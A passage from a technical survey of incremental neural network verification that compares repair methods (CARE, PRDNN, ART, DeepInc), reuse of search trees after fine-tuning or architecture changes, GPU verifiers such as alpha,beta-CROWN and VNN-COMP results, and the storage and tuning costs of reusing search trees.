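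| Method | Target property repaired (of 5) | Other safety properties that hold (of 15) | Robustness properties that hold (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| PRDNN | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| ART | 5 | 15 | 34 |
| ART with DeepInc, 1% clamp | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| ART with DeepInc, 3% clamp | 2 | 13 | 37 |
| ART with DeepInc, 5% clamp | 3 | 14 | 38 |

Plain ART repaired all five networks and kept every other safety property. The clamped version repaired at most three. It beat ART only on local robustness, keeping one to four more properties out of 50. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method breaks fewer properties than existing ones. It does break fewer than CARE and PRDNN, but ART did better on the main task.

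With the 1% clamp, exactly seven of the ten robustness properties hold on each of the five networks, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many held before the repair. If all ten did, then trained changes of at most 1% broke three of them, although random changes of up to 5% broke none in the earlier test. That would raise a question about the reasoning behind the clamp. If three were already false before the repair, the robustness results do not show damage from it.

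The experiment shows that DeepInc can work in a repair loop, but not that it makes the loop faster. Yang and colleagues don't report running times for the loop or compare it with one that uses Marabou instead. A successful repair changes a SAT result to UNSAT, which leaves DeepInc with fewer old proofs to reuse, so I expect a smaller speedup here than in the random tests, where every verdict stayed the same.

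*Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* (Tang, 2024) is also motivated by repair and extends IVAN. Its tool, I-IVAN, first checks the subproblems that contained counterexamples on the original network, and reuses information from the old bound computations. It was up to 7.71 times faster than IVAN on MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. This order should help most when a repair has failed, because the violation is then likely to be in the same subproblems.

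### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may be the most common reason to re-verify a network, but none of the three main papers tests it. Ugare and colleagues name it as a motivation for IVAN. *Toward Continuous Verification of DNNs* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper from the same group, lists it again beside quantization and pruning in a summary of the group's earlier work.

More recent work has not clearly filled the gap in tests on fine-tuned networks. Olive's 2025 experiments use quantized and pruned networks. The tools in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* and by De Palma and colleagues reuse results between queries on a network whose weights stay the same. Such tests may exist elsewhere, but they have not become standard in evaluations of these methods.

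The closest evidence comes from Cheng and Yan, who fine-tuned a steering network, and from Wei and Liu, who re-verified networks during training. Both found large savings, but neither method reuses a tree of ReLU splits, so their results do not show how useful such a tree remains after further training.

Random perturbations are a poor substitute for testing fine-tuned networks. The changes a random perturbation makes to a neuron's weights have independent signs, so their effects partly cancel, whereas training changes the weights together to alter the outputs. A fine-tuned network may therefore behave more differently from the original than a randomly perturbed one with a change of the same norm. For a particular property, however, fine-tuning may have less effect than a random perturbation, since training on new data might barely affect the network near an old image.

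Fine-tuning only the last layer should suit tree reuse best, because each input stays in the same leaf and only the final bound changes. Theorem 4 applies directly if the biases also stay fixed. Ugare and colleagues also mention transfer learning, which adapts a network to a new task. This often means replacing the last layer with one for different classes, so the old property may no longer make sense.

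### Changes of architecture

All three methods require the original and updated networks to have the same architecture. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* includes this requirement in its definition of incremental verification. Yang and colleagues leave structural changes to future work, with a view to verifiers that start with a simplified network and add detail whenever the simplification produces a spurious counterexample. Each refinement changes the structure slightly, so an incremental verifier could save work at every step.

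The soundness argument for plain reuse would allow some structural changes. If a developer adds neurons, the old tree still covers the whole input region because it contains no splits on them. If a developer removes a neuron, the verifier can keep it with its weights and bias set to zero. Every input then falls on the same side of any split on that neuron, and the other side is either empty or repeats the same inputs, which is harmless. The verifier could also delete these splits before it starts.

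Trees built by input splitting can be reused even more widely, because their edges refer only to input ranges. They apply to any network with the same inputs, whatever its layers look like. The old splits may work poorly for a very different network, but as with any starting tree, this affects only the running time. None of the three papers tests these extensions.

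## What the speedups were measured against

Each speedup compares an incremental run with a from-scratch run of a particular verifier. The main baselines all run on CPUs, whereas the fastest verifiers today run on graphics processors (GPUs). The same technique can save minutes on a CPU verifier but a second on a GPU verifier.

### The baselines

| Method | Networks | Neurons | Main baseline | Computer |
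|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | MNIST and CIFAR10 classifiers | 512 to 9,508 | branch and bound with linear programs | 64-core processor |
| IVAN | ACAS-XU | 300 | RefineZono | 64-core processor |
| DeepInc | ACAS-XU | 300 | Marabou | eight-core laptop |

For the image classifiers, Ugare and colleagues used Gurobi to solve a linear program for each subproblem, relaxing the ReLUs with Ehlers's triangles. Their branching heuristic is based on zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a central value plus a weighted sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1. Every ambiguous ReLU adds an error term, and that term's weight at the output indicates how much relaxing the ReLU loosens the bound. RefineZono uses zonotopes to compute the bounds themselves.

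The analyzer solves linear programs, which is slow. On the five harder int8 properties of FCN-MNIST discussed earlier, each analyzer call took about 0.33 seconds with the baseline and 0.34 with IVAN, so IVAN was faster there because it made fewer calls. A GPU verifier can bound a subproblem in far less time, so avoiding a call saves much less time.

### How fast current verifiers are

The leading GPU verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds a network's output by passing linear functions through the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains how it avoids solving a linear program at each leaf. The verifier gives each split assumption a multiplier β, which sets a penalty for breaking the assumption, and adds the penalties to the function it is bounding. It then improves the multipliers by gradient steps. All of this consists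 of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for thousands of subproblems at once. With input splitting, the number can reach tens of thousands, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

The best public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won both tracks and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main one, on a cloud machine with a single 24 GB GPU. These are its results on the benchmarks closest to the networks in this field, plus one with much larger networks:

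| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 128 ReLUs | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CORA | 1,750 ReLUs | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| ReluSplitter | ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, some altered to be harder | 180 s | 120 of 120 |
| Challenging Certified Training | much larger image classifiers | 360 s | 38 of 60 |

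ReluSplitter is probably the closest match to the image experiments because some of its problems come from the OVAL21 family, which Zhang and colleagues used to test Olive. Two of those networks have the same neuron counts as two of IVAN's CIFAR10 classifiers.

On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN typically took less than 2.5 seconds, and one of the harder problems took 12.9 seconds. These times exclude about 5.6 seconds for starting the program. nnenum solved 183 of the 186 problems without a GPU, so a GPU is not essential for networks this small.

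The baselines, Marabou and RefineZono, did not take part in the competition, so there is no direct comparison, but the time limits suggest a large gap. In DeepInc's tests on ACAS-XU networks, Marabou timed out once even with a limit of 20,000 seconds, while α,β-CROWN solved all the standard properties on the original networks within 116 seconds. The networks, some of the properties and the computers differ, but a developer using Marabou would probably save more time by switching verifiers than by using DeepInc for its twofold speedup.

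Many problems don't need a search tree, so reusing one cannot help with them. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then computes bounds once for the whole region. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems (46%) without splitting.

Some problems on larger networks are still slow to verify. Before choosing the 60 problems for Challenging Certified Training, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers. The verifier failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. Those timeouts alone took about 830 hours of computing, so a better search method could save the most time on problems like these.

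### What reuse could still save on a GPU

An idealized example shows how batching changes the savings. Suppose a GPU can bound up to 4,096 subproblems in one batch, and each batch takes 0.1 seconds however full it is. The old tree is perfectly balanced, and the updated network needs the same splits.

A fresh search bounds the root first, then its two children, then four grandchildren, and so on. If the tree has 1,024 leaves, this takes 11 batches, most of them nearly empty. With reuse, the verifier puts all 1,024 leaves into one batch.

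| Leaves in the tree | Batches from scratch | Batches with reuse | Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 s |
| 1,048,576 | 523 | 256 | 2.04 | 27 s |

The first speedup is far above the twofold limit for plain reuse because the time now depends on the number of batches rather than the number of calls. But it saves only one second, and adding the 5.6 seconds needed to start the program to both runs lowers the speedup to about 1.2. If each call took 0.33 seconds and calls were made one at a time, skipping the same internal nodes would save more than five minutes.

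In the larger tree most batches are full, so the speedup is close to 2 again.

Better splits could save much more. Suppose the million-leaf tree contains three useless levels of splits, and the verifier uses the old run to avoid them. The new tree has one eighth as many leaves, and even a search from the root takes 75 batches instead of 523. Starting from the leaves of the smaller tree would reduce this to 32. IVAN's pruning and reordering therefore seem more promising for a GPU verifier than plain reuse, provided that old scores still predict which splits will help.

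It is uncertain whether reusing search trees speeds up re-verification of large networks. De Palma and colleagues saved almost no time by caching leaves on their larger networks, but they did not test whether learning from old splits would help.

A GPU verifier could also reuse its multipliers, β, from before the weight update. Any nonnegative β gives a valid lower bound, so the old values are safe to reuse, although they may give a loose bound. The verifier could apply them to the new weights and improve them with a few gradient steps. This might matter when it starts directly from the leaves, because it then has no multipliers from parent nodes.

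α,β-CROWN derives extra constraints, called cutting planes, during a search to tighten its bounds. However, the verifier would have to prove these again after an update, because they were proved only for the old network.

Olive's ordering would matter less on a GPU. If all the old leaves fit into one batch, the verifier checks them together and their order makes no difference. Ordering could still help when the tree fills many batches, or when the verifier must choose which open leaves to split next.

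A quick attack may also find many counterexamples before the tree search starts. In the competition's main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The largest speedups of DeepInc and Olive come from properties that the updated network violates, so a fair test on a modern verifier should run the attack before both the incremental and the from-scratch search.

### Whether current verifiers reuse old trees

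VNN-COMP has no track for updated networks. Its two tracks differ only in how many participants voted for each benchmark. Each problem consists of one network, one property and a time limit, with no way to supply a search tree from an earlier version of the network.

None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions reusing a search after a weight update, though three come close:

- **ACT** comes from a group that includes authors of *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* and uses ideas from that paper to guide its search. It can refine many subproblems in parallel on a GPU, so work related to Olive has reached such a verifier, but apparently without the old tree.
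- **NNV** can analyze a network whose weights may vary within given limits. This resembles Wei and Liu's interval networks more than tree reuse.
- **SobolBox** caches samples and output bounds between runs. It estimates these bounds from sampled inputs, so they cannot prove a property.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* likewise describes current tools as starting each query from scratch, even when the network stays the same.

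No published experiment appears to have measured IVAN-style reuse inside a GPU verifier, although a lesser-known one may exist. Published experiments compared Olive and DeepInc with α,β-CROWN, which started from scratch. These comparisons can show which tool is faster, but not how much faster α,β-CROWN would be if it reused an old tree.

Programming effort may not be the main obstacle. Using an AI coding assistant, two researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to build Vibecheck, the GPU verifier that came second in both tracks.

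The competition's cersyve benchmark has networks suitable for a small test of tree reuse. These networks certify the safety of control systems and come in pairs, one pre-trained and one fine-tuned. The main papers on tree reuse left out fine-tuning updates. However, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, and most of the proofs took only one or two seconds, so a useful test would need harder properties.

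### Costs outside the reported ratios

The speedups include only the time spent verifying the updated network, not the first run on the original. If the developer had to verify the original anyway, saving its search tree takes almost no extra computation. But a developer who plans to deploy only the quantized version would have to verify the original just to get a tree.

Suppose the original network takes as long to verify as each updated version takes from scratch, and reuse gives a speedup of S. Verifying the original and reusing its search tree then saves time overall only after more than S/(S − 1) updates. This takes two updates at IVAN's average speedup of about 2.2 on image classifiers, and three at its int8 average of 1.64. With a single update, verifying the original first would always take longer in total than verifying the updated network from scratch.

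The developer has to store a tree for every property, but IVAN's trees are small. If each node stores the number of a ReLU and a lower bound in 12 bytes, a 345-node tree takes about 4 kilobytes. Separate trees for the nine inequalities of each of 10,000 digit images would take about 370 megabytes, even if every tree had 345 nodes.

On a GPU verifier, storage could become a limit. The splits and bounds of a million-leaf tree would take about 25 megabytes. For a network with 6,000 ReLUs, storing one four-byte multiplier per ReLU at every leaf would take about 25 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of the GPU that α,β-CROWN used in the competition. A verifier might therefore keep only the splits, or the multipliers of a few leaves.

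**Tuning.** Ugare and colleagues tuned α and θ automatically, but their speedup formula counts only verification time. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose tuning takes 50 trial runs over the whole batch of properties, each as long as a run with the final settings:

| FCN-MNIST update | Baseline | IVAN | Saved per update | Cost of 50 trials | Updates to repay it |
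|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int16 | 179 s | 41 s | 139 s | 2,044 s | 15 |
| int8 | 196 s | 100 s | 96 s | 4,999 s | 53 |

In general, with a speedup of S, the time saved equals the time spent on K trials after K/(S − 1) updates. With a speedup of 1.2, it would take 250 updates to make up for 50 trials. A faster computer does not change this number if it speeds up the trials and both verifiers equally. Poor settings make some trials slower, so the actual number could be higher. A developer can spend less time on trials by tuning on a few properties or, if the networks are similar enough, by using the same settings for several of them.

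Verifiers that start from scratch often need tuning too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose their tools' parameters before the organizers published the final test sets. A fair comparison would give these verifiers the same tuning time as those that reuse search trees.
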